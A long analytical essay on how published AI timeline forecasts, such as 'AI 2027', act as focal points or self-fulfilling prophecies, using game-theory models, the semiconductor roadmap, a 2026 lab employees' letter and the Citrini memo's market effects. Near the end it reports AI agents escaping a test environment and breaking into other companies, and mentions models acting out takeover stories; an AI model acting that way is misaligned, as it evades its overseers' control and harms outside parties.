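*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the 2022 survey, raised the suspicion that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent when they all went back to "the same (e.g.) ten people". It proposed that people who haven't formed their own view name the person they are following, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask how the other person arrived at it. In one sample answer, the speaker had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but didn't know whether they accepted its assumptions. In another, the speaker had no independent view and didn't know whom to trust.

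A commenter on the post wrote that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach some threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those smart people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, so the dozen people were largely repeating one opinion. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, so tracing a claim to a single source doesn't refute it.

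Disclosure only works if people know where their views came from, and the respondent whose dates had "trickled down" hadn't noticed this until the survey. Another commenter warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical arguments may think the arguments persuaded them, when they actually trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have passed on only the arguments for one side.

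Forecasters can make this easier by keeping two dates, one from their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views. Someone might say, "My own guess is 2040, but I've moved to 2034 because of Lifland." A listener who has already allowed for Lifland's forecast then knows to use 2040.

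## Why a published date becomes a focal point

An organisation can plan for AGI in 2027 even if nobody in it expects AGI that year. A company may hurry because it thinks its rivals are hurrying, an investor may want to back the firms that other investors will soon back, and a ministry may want its rules ready when other countries have theirs. Each has to guess which date its peers will plan around, and a date that everyone has seen is an easy guess. All three would gain from matching their peers even if nobody knew when AGI would arrive, unlike people in an informational cascade, who follow others because they think the others know something.

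### Schelling's meeting problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City on a given day if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than eleven o'clock, but people chose it because they expected the other person to choose it and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. Focal points depend on who is choosing, and Schelling thought the station might have been popular because the respondents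 lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Similarly, 2027 could be a focal point for people who follow AI but not for anyone else.

People often accept a focal point that suits someone else better. In another of Schelling's games, two players each chose heads or tails and won nothing unless they matched. If both chose heads, the first player won $3 and the second won $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of the 22 first players chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 second players, who would have won more if both had chosen tails. A ministry that needs five years to write its rules might likewise prefer everyone to plan for 2032, but work towards 2027 because it expects companies and other governments to do so.

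These were informal exercises with a few dozen people, but later researchers have widely replicated the results, according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*. AI timelines differ from the meeting problem because any meeting place works if both people go there, whereas AGI will arrive at a particular time whatever people have agreed on (although enough companies hurrying towards 2027 could bring it closer). Planners therefore have to care about being right as well as about matching one another.

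### Matching the truth and matching other people

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model in which people have both aims. It draws on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which contestants try to guess what the others will pick, because the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice.

In the model, each actor chooses a number, which here is a date to plan for. The actor's losses grow with the square of the distance from the true date, which has weight 1 − r, and from other actors' dates, which have weight r. Everyone sees a public signal y and knows that the others see it too. Each actor also has a private signal x. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the two precisions are α for the public signal and β for the private one. The best choice is

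a = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Suppose a published forecast gives 2027, a company's own researchers say 2034, and the two are equally precise. If the company cares only about the truth, r is 0 and the formula gives the midpoint, mid-2030. If r is 0.8, the published date gets a weight of 1/1.2, or about 83%, and the company plans for early 2028.

The company still thinks mid-2030 is the best estimate of the true date. But it expects other companies to have private estimates scattered around mid-2030 and each to average its own estimate with 2027, so it puts their average belief at late 2028. It also thinks those companies expect an average belief of late 2027. Each further step of this reasoning halves the remaining distance to 2027, and the later steps count for more when r is high.

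Every actor in this model weighs its evidence correctly and without bias, and each plan is the best response to the others. Learning accounts for three and a half of the nearly six years between the company's private estimate and its plan, and coordination accounts for the rest. An outsider who saw only the plan could easily wrongly conclude that the company believes AGI will arrive in early 2028, or that it has anchored on 2027.

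Better private evidence reduces the published date's influence but doesn't eliminate it. If every company's own estimate were four times as precise as that date, this company would expect AGI in mid-2032 but plan for early 2030.

### Whether publishing a date does harm

In the model, one actor's gain from being close to the average is another's loss, so agreement alone does not benefit the group. The group does better only when plans are closer to the truth. An error in the public date moves every plan in the same direction, and because actors want to match each other, they give that date more weight than its accuracy warrants. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can therefore leave the group worse off.

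Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out when this happens. The condition is

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/8 when r is 3/4, so the condition can hold only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as a private one. If companies' own estimates are typically off by five years, the published date would typically have to be off by more than 14 years. Svensson considered this extremely unlikely for central banks, which put far more resources into forecasting than any private firm does.

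This condition applies to small improvements in a public signal that already exists. Publishing a date where there was none leaves the group worse off if α/β is below 2r − 1, which is much easier to meet. At r = 0.8, again assuming private errors of five years, a published date does harm if its typical error is more than about 6.5 years. An error that large is quite plausible for AGI, since forecasters' own 80% ranges often span decades. If the published date is as precise as the private estimates, publication still helps, reducing the typical error of the plans from 5 years to about 4.2.

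Most organisations have little evidence of their own about AGI, so a careful published forecast is probably more precise than anything they could produce. AI companies are the most likely exception, because they have internal data.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but questioned the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. In their example, a mistaken conventional wisdom has influenced all the private estimates. A forecaster has two sources, one of which contains the same mistake. If r is 0.5 and the two sources are equally accurate, combining them would make the published estimate twice as precise as using the clean source alone, but would also increase the average squared error of people's plans by about 12%.

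Svensson answered that a forecaster could average many private estimates, which would make the contaminated source more accurate than in this example and worth using. The disagreement matters for AI forecasting because forecasters share so many sources. A forecaster who works from separate evidence may help planners more than a somewhat more accurate one whose estimate already reflects the consensus.

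Agreement can also be valuable in itself, for instance when countries need compatible rules. When the economist Michael Woodford added this benefit to the model, he found that more precise public information always helped.

### How people use shared numbers in experiments

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested the model with 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg. A computer drew a hidden number for each pair of players, then gave each player a private hint and both players a shared one. Every hint was within 10 of the hidden number. Players earned more for choosing a number close to the hidden one, to their partner's choice, or to both, depending on r.

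The table shows the weight players gave their private hint in the main sessions. Where the researchers reported later rounds separately, the table uses those rounds. The last two columns apply the weights to the example of 2027 and 2034.

| r | Predicted weight | Observed weight | Predicted plan | Plan at observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2030 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.48 | Start of 2030 | Spring 2030 |
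| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | Spring 2029 | Start of 2030 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | Start of 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Players relied more on the shared hint as matching became more important, though still less than the model predicts. They behaved roughly as if they expected their partner to choose the midpoint between the hints, without considering that the partner might be reasoning about them in the same way. A company that reasoned like this with r = 0.8 would plan for early 2029 instead of early 2028. Cornand and Heinemann also calculated that if everyone reasons this way, more precise public information always helps, even in the original model.

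The shared hint was still very useful. When only matching mattered, players with just a shared hint averaged about 92 points out of 100, and players with just private hints averaged about 10.

In these games the experimenters set r, whereas real organisations have some choice about how much to care what others do. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, let 252 participants choose how much weight to give to matching others. In theory they should have given it all the weight whenever they had a public hint. They gave it 63% in one condition where the public and private hints were equally precise, and only 31% when the private hint was eight times as precise. Each condition had only six groups, and they varied a lot, but the result suggests that a company with good internal data may not try very hard to match the consensus.

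A public signal can also discourage people from gathering their own evidence. Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) found that releasing a public signal in a laboratory financial market reduced demand for private information, and that prices reflected the signal too heavily. If organisations stop making their own AI forecasts because a well-known one exists, they will be less likely to notice if it is wrong.

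Time pressure may affect focal points and anchors differently. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Luini (2018), in *Does Focality Depend on the Mode of Cognition?*, asked 138 people to pick the most popular of three colours, numbers, shapes or letters, and made one option stand out by showing it twice. People who had to explain their choice in writing picked that option more often than the control group. People with only six seconds to decide picked it less often, whereas time pressure made no detectable difference to anchoring in Röseler and colleagues' studies. However, the participants differed considerably across the three conditions, so it is uncertain why their choices differed.

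### Whether AI organisations gain from matching

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI organisations, so its size and even its sign are conjecture. Standards bodies probably have the strongest reason to match, since a standard achieves little until others are ready to adopt it. A start-up may also do better if its plans fit the date its investors have in mind. Hiring incentives are mixed, because researchers may want to join a field when their peers do, but a company that recruits at the same time as its rivals has to pay more.

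The model fits races poorly. A company that expects its rivals to finish in 2027 wants to finish before them, and being a year late would hurt it much more than being a year early. The model treats both errors as equally bad and places every plan between the actor's own estimate and the published date, whereas a race could push plans earlier than either.

Other actors gain from acting differently from everyone else. An investor can profit by disagreeing with the market and being right, and a grant-maker can do more good with long projects if everyone else has stopped funding them. Morris and Shin showed that such actors give extra weight to their private evidence. If r is −1 in the earlier example, the company plans for late 2031, more than a year after it expects AGI. Morris and Shin also describe a 1962 model by Roy Radner in which two teammates do worst when they make errors in the same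 direction. Two funders who want to prepare for both early and late AGI are in a similar position.

### What makes one date stand out

People can converge on a year with little to guide them. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, asked Swiss army officer candidates to write down any year, past, present or future, and offered them money for matching a partner. Between 48% and 65% of each group wrote the current year. People could plausibly converge on a year in a well-known title in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

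Round numbers also attract people. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money, 12 chose $1,000,000 and only three chose an amount that wasn't a power of ten. This preference would favour 2030 over 2027, so something else must explain why 2027 is prominent. Its prominence may come from military planners in Washington, who were already using the year for reasons unrelated to AI.

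A date is more likely to become a focal point if it is the only obvious candidate. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met there, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. If that carries over to forecasts, 2027 should become a weaker focal point when equally prominent forecasters name 2028 or 2030.

The evidence that a prominent author helps make a date a focal point is indirect. Schelling asked people to imagine that a finder and an owner had to divide $16 without talking, and would lose it all if their claims exceeded $16 in total. A respected mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and told the finder that the owner had heard the same suggestion. All 15 respondents followed it. Respect may have mattered less than the lack of any other suggestion. A famous forecaster has a similar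 advantage because people can assume others have heard the forecast too.

A scenario like *AI 2027* may be easier to remember and discuss than a table of probabilities, which would make it easier to assume that others know the date. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared a date in a story with the same date on its own.

People coordinate less well on a prominent option when it pays less than the others. Gächter and colleagues also asked pairs to choose the same slice of a circle divided into three, with one slice in white so that it stood out. When all the slices paid the same, the chance of a match was between 37% and 52%, depending on the group. When the white slice paid slightly less, the chance fell to about a third, no better than picking at random. If being ready by 2027 means paying much more for chips, AI companies may all prefer a later year without agreeing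 on which one.

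## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Companies and governments could change when AGI arrives by planning around a forecast, although in the focal-point model that date is fixed and they can only guess it well or badly. Companies that hurry to be ready for 2027 may bring AGI forward, while a government alarmed by the same date may delay it. The outcome is the same whether they anchored on 2027, deferred to the forecaster or expected others to act on the date.

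A prediction that makes itself come true is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to take their money out, which makes it fail. In another of his examples, which resembles the worry about an AI race, two nations think war is inevitable and arm against each other, and the build-up helps to cause the war. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true.

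Merton warned that a prophet will point to the result as proof of having been right from the start. If AGI did arrive in 2027, its arrival alone wouldn't show whether *AI 2027* had merely predicted it or helped to cause it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. For AGI, that means asking whether it would have come later if everyone had expected it in 2035.

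Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what causes the outcome. Depositors in a bank run think the bank was failing anyway. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs counts this as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI company that knowingly hurries because its rivals are hurrying is more like the drivers than the depositors.

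### When a public forecast can still be correct

A public forecast can be right by more than luck even if publishing it changes the outcome. Two papers showed this in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their shared argument. Let P be the published prediction and R(P) the outcome that follows from publishing it. The prediction is correct if R(P) = P. At least one correct prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

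Suppose the announced and actual waits for AGI both lie between 0 and 50 years. If the forecaster announces 0, the actual wait can't be shorter, and if the forecaster announces 50, it can't be longer. So for some announcement from 0 to 50, the actual wait must equal the announced one.

A simple version of R is

T = a + kD

where D is the announced wait in years, T is the actual wait, and k is the change in the actual wait for each year added to the announcement. The correct announcement is a/(1 − k). The table uses invented numbers for two possible reactions.

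| Reaction to a near date | a | k | Actual wait if D = 2 | Actual wait if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 6 | 0.4 | 6.8 years | 10 years |
| Caution | 14 | −0.4 | 13.2 years | 10 years |

In both cases, only an announcement of 10 years is correct. When people race, announcing 2 years instead of 10 brings AGI forward by 3.2 years, but the forecast is still 4.8 years too early. When people respond with caution, the same announcement delays AGI by 3.2 years and is 11.2 years too early. For every announced date to come true, k would have to be 1 and a would have to be 0, meaning AGI would arrive whenever people expected it. A bank run may roughly work this way, but AGI also depends on research and hardware, which expectations alone can't produce.

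To find the correct announcement, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how many will believe it. Suppose that in the racing case only half believe the forecast, while the rest still expect a 20-year wait. The average expectation is then D/2 + 10, which gives T = 10 + 0.2D, and the correct announcement moves from 10 years to 12.5. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast may exist even if no forecaster can ever find it.

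A forecast that stays correct after it is published may not exist if the reaction to it is abrupt. Suppose governments halt development whenever the forecast is five years or less, which delays AGI to year 12, and otherwise do nothing, in which case AGI arrives in year 4. Every published date is then wrong, because any forecast of five years or less delays AGI to year 12 and any longer forecast lets it arrive in year 4. The forecaster could still publish a conditional forecast, such as "four years unless governments step in". Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data.

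Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. Companies in a race behave like trackers, and funders who look for neglected projects behave like hermits.

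Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as *performative prediction*, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper. They found that when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that its earlier predictions have changed, the process settles down if people don't react too strongly. In the racing example, a forecaster who announced 2 years and saw 6.8 could announce 6.8 next time and see 8.72, then 9.49, and so on towards 10. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson apply the idea to AI systems whose predictions affect the world. AGI forecasters can't learn by repetition in this way, because the first arrival of AGI will happen only once.

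### Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

Chip-making is the best-documented case of an industry that planned around a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years, and chip-makers stayed fairly close to that pace for decades. Moore later described Moore's law, as the forecast came to be known, as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind their competitors if they didn't keep up with it.

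Chip-makers had an unusually strong reason to coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, design software and test equipment, mostly from different companies, and all must be ready at about the same time. A supplier that is three years early has no customers, and one that is late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a roadmap, later an international project, that gave dates and technical requirements for each generation. Its tables used colours to mark the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers and university researchers could see where work was needed.

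The 1994 edition of the semiconductor roadmap put the 180-nanometre generation in 2001, but the 1997 edition moved it to 1999, and manufacturers started selling those chips that year. Companies seem to have treated the published dates partly as dates to beat. If so, this is a real example of the racing equation, in which a forecast speeds up the outcome and so turns out wrong.

Much of the progress would probably have happened anyway. Moore was extending a trend that already existed, and it continued for more than 25 years before the first roadmap. Fitting more components on a chip also made each one cheaper, which gave competing firms reason enough to keep going. And the roadmap couldn't overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 20 gigahertz by 2016, but chips that fast would have overheated, and processors that year ran at about 4. The roadmap probably mainly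 affected the timing of each generation, perhaps by a year or two, but this can't be tested because the 1990s can't be repeated without it.

A forecast date for AGI gives companies much less to coordinate on than the chip roadmap did. Equipment-makers could learn from the roadmap what to build and how precise it had to be, while "AGI by 2027" contains no specifications. Such a date could still make companies hurry, as the roadmap's dates apparently did, but it can't get hundreds of suppliers ready for the same step.

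### The dispute over "AI 2027"

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, wrote soon after *AI 2027* came out that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang explained why in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica Dai. *AI 2027* moves smoothly from one event to the next and its authors stress their forecasting credentials, so readers who haven't thought much about AI may conclude that the outcome is more or less inevitable. It also includes little about where a different decision would have changed the outcome. People who feel they have no influence over the future are less likely to try to change it. Hype can also make a trend real, as in venture capital, where an idea attracts money because it is popular and the money then helps it win the market.

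Huang also accused the team of misleading readers about uncertainty by drawing one specific line and then saying that the margins of error were wide. Huang thought honest error bars would have filled the whole plot and asked, "why anchor us on this line?"

Kokotajlo replied to Huang online and, by Huang's account, said the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to influence events that much. He said the team would publish recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also said he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

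In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo admitted to a more serious worry, that AI companies would use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster. They might also cite China, or a less careful rival, as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thought they would find another justification if the scenario didn't exist, and that the benefits of public awareness were well worth the risk. He compared keeping quiet to seeing a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody in case the driver accelerated.

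Nobody seems to have tested whether readers found the scenario inevitable. Huang mentioned a friend in AI safety who was discouraged by it, while Kokotajlo thought that most readers hadn't mistaken it for a confident prediction. The two endings should make the outcome seem less inevitable, but which one happens depends on whether a small committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, and Huang found it bleak that a couple of people would decide everything.

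Huang's complaint about anchoring fits the evidence that warnings do little to prevent it, and Lifland's impression that some readers had fixed on 2027. But a changed estimate affects when AGI arrives only if it changes what somebody does, and most readers have no control over AI budgets or laws.

Kokotajlo claims that the companies would have raced anyway. Biggs similarly doubts that belief caused behaviour in one of Merton's own examples, in which white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them inferior. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would have made little difference. Kokotajlo's claim is plausible for the leading AI companies, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years before *AI 2027* came out. It is weaker for investors and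 officials who had no date in mind. Kokotajlo probably also underrated the scenario's reach, as Huang suspected. Its readers included the US vice president, JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Kokotajlo's position has some tension in it, since a scenario that can persuade people to slow AI development might also persuade people to speed it up. The best answer is that the AI companies already expected AGI soon, so the scenario was mostly news to people with less to gain from a race. That would make caution the larger effect, but it depends on who the scenario reached and what they could do about it.

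Several companies are developing AI, so one that slows down alone may just fall behind. Kokotajlo considered this problem while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, in which companies a few months behind the leader start calling for safety rules because they no longer expect to win.

Sun suggested that the prophecy could also fulfil itself if AI models were trained on stories about AI takeovers and learned to act them out. Kokotajlo thought developers should remove *AI 2027* from the training data but shouldn't trust any system that was safe only because they had done so.

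### "AI 2040: Plan A"

AI Futures Project published its recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, fifteen months after the original scenario. Its announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the US and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios reports that the plan calls for an international deal with a verified slowdown. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose almost everything except their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that outsiders could check their work.

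The new plan answers several of Huang's objections. Huang thought the team underrated coordination, and the plan is mostly about coordination. It also identifies decisions that would change the outcome. But Huang had wanted the recommendations to appear with the forecast, and by July 2026 many people had known about the 2027 forecast for over a year without the recommendations.

Most readers still have little to do in the *AI 2040* plan, because two governments would have to take the decisive steps. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread struggled to see who it was for, and suspected much of it was "too 'out there'" to persuade policymakers. A reader of the announcement thought the plan assumed political leaders would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and wondered why the US government never takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still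 good to recommend the right course to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

The year in the new title, "AI 2040", is the date that the authors want governments to aim for, and the date without intervention is a decade earlier. Someone who sees the title after "AI 2027" could easily think that the team had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years. In the equation, the plan would work by raising a, the part of the wait that doesn't depend on what anyone announces.

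### Company target dates

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for having an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast. Unlike a forecaster, a manager may choose a date that the staff will probably miss, to make them work faster. Sam Altman can also affect the result directly by giving the project more people and computers.

The target is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends to work on, but weaker evidence of when it will succeed. It isn't much of a commitment, since the company faces no particular consequence for missing it. No agreed test exists for an automated researcher, so OpenAI could announce one in March 2028 that outsiders would consider only a good assistant. Rivals may still treat March 2028 as a date to beat, as chip-makers apparently did with the roadmap.

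Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the company's "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls. A long pause in 2027 would make OpenAI's March 2028 target hard to meet. Anyone who uses that target as a forecast should allow for the chance that OpenAI will pause, and that it would be reluctant to do so as the date approaches.

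### Racing and braking

There is good evidence that competition speeds up AI development, but much less evidence that published dates add to it. A company may rush because a rival released a better model, without thinking about 2027. Kokotajlo's worry about fundraising was a guess about what companies would do. Neither he nor Huang gave an example of a company that had sped up because of the scenario.

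The clearest evidence of a move towards slowing AI development is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

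An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's employees on LinkedIn. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatures don't fit very well with Kokotajlo's idea that companies call for rules once they fall behind. Anthropic had some of the strongest models and supplied the most signatures. The head of Meta, which was further behind, attacked rival labs on the same day for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

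Short timelines were part of the case for the letter. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, noted that many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and argued that the work on international coordination was therefore urgent. Some insiders thus saw the prospect of AGI arriving soon as a reason to prepare to slow AI development. This doesn't show that the letter was a response to *AI 2027*, because company employees have their own evidence about how fast AI is improving.

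Other events that year may explain the letter better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Nolan reports this incident seems to have caused widespread alarm inside the labs. By then, *AI 2027* had been out for more than a year and *AI 2040* for less than three weeks.

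The letter's signatories asked only for the means to delay AGI, so the letter hasn't delayed it by itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic afterwards about the choices governments and companies would make, but stressed that his new probabilities were guesses and also reflected other evidence from the previous two months.

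Racing and braking could both be happening, and a small overall effect could be the result of two large effects that mostly cancel out. If racing adds 0.4 to k and braking subtracts 0.3, the net value is 0.1. If 10 years is still the correct announcement, announcing 2 years would then lead to an actual wait of 9.2 years, only 0.8 years shorter than if 10 were announced.

Companies can also react to a forecast faster than governments. They can move money and staff within months, whereas governments might need years to agree on a slowdown and work out how to verify it. A forecast of AGI in two years could therefore speed up companies at once but alarm governments too late for them to do much. The signatories' case for building the tools early rests on this difficulty, because governments that already had the tools could respond in time even if the forecast date were near.

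## Effects on financial markets and investment

Investors can react to a forecast within minutes, and their trades affect public prices. A published date's effects may therefore be visible in markets, but they are hard to separate from the effects of other news that day.

### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published a 7,000-word piece of fiction called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen 38% from its peak. In the story, AI lets companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. Companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah, who runs an AI-focused investment fund, according to Newswav's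 *Doomsday AI report goes viral*. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

US shares fell the next day. The table combines closing figures from CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026), Nazareth's *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), SiliconANGLE (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

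| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | Main competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | New tariffs |
| Fund of software companies | 4.8% | Sell-off already under way |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Withdrawal limits at Blue Owl, another investment firm |
| American Express | 7.2% | New tariffs |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | 6.6% | New tariffs |
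| Mastercard | 5.8% | New tariffs |
| Visa | 4.5% | New tariffs |

President Trump had announced on the Saturday that a temporary import tariff would be 15%, not the 10% announced the day before. That could explain a fall in the whole market, but it doesn't easily explain why card companies fell several times as far as the average share.

IBM had its worst day since October 2000 after Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The Dow Jones index fell 822 points that day. It weights companies by share price, so IBM's drop of almost $34 a share accounted for roughly 200 of those points. Headlines that attributed the whole fall to the memo therefore overstated its effect by including losses from Anthropic's announcement.

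The timing also fits poorly with the memo as the cause of the fall. The memo had been public since Sunday, but the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and even rose briefly, which surprised Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers. By 12:05 in New York the index was down 71.55 points, according to Briefing.com's midday update (2026), and it closed down 71.76, so nearly all of the decline came in the first two and a half hours. Perhaps traders needed that long to read the memo or to learn that others were selling. Futures had already fallen overnight.

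Investors were already nervous before Citrini published its memo. Technology shares lost more than 5% in the first four trading days of February, according to Interactive Brokers (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies they thought AI would hurt. The advertising software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value that day, even though its profits beat analysts' expectations, according to the same report. The S&P 500 fell more that day than it did after the memo.

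The usual method is an *event study*, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and treats the rest of the day's move as the effect of the news. If DoorDash normally moves 1.5% for every 1% in the S&P 500, the market explains 1.5 points of its 6.6% fall and leaves 5.1 to explain. But the method can't divide those 5.1 points between two pieces of news that arrived together. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns about this problem with AI news, which often moves shares in companies it never mentions. There doesn't seem to be a published event study of 23 February, and one would need minute-by-minute prices to be much use.

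### The date, the story or the fear

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a rebuttal on 24 February. It pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. It expected adoption to be slow at first and then level off, as with earlier technologies. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power, and companies would keep the workers if that demand pushed the price of computing above the price of labour.

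Citadel's last argument was that, as a matter of accounting, total output equals total spending, so if AI raises output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise as well. This rules out a boom in output alongside a collapse in total demand. But consumer spending could still fall while data-centre construction made up the difference, and that fall would be bad for American Express.

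The rebuttal was mostly about speed and economics and hardly depended on the 2028 date. The exact year also has a limited effect on share prices. Suppose AI might permanently halve a card company's profits, and investors discount those profits by 5% a year after allowing for growth. The damage would remove about 45% of the company's value if it began in mid-2028, and about 25% if it began in 2040. To produce a 7.2% fall like American Express's, investors would have to raise their probability of this outcome by about 16 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second. A near date makes the fall easier to explain, but traders could have sold without believing the damage would begin in 2028.

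The best evidence that the memo affected the market is which shares fell. Software shares had been falling for weeks, but Citrini's fictional memo gave investors a reason to worry about card and delivery companies too, and several that it discussed fell sharply. The memo therefore probably spread an existing fear to more companies. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction, and "partly" seems right. The effect of the memo's date can't be isolated, because nobody published an otherwise identical memo with a different date, such as 2035. Some traders may also have sold only because they expected others to react to the memo by selling, without changing their own beliefs about AI.

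Citrini had said that the fictional date in its memo was not a prediction, but the date became a deadline in a betting market. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) reports that traders could bet on whether the scenario would happen three days after the memo appeared. The market closes on 1 July 2028.

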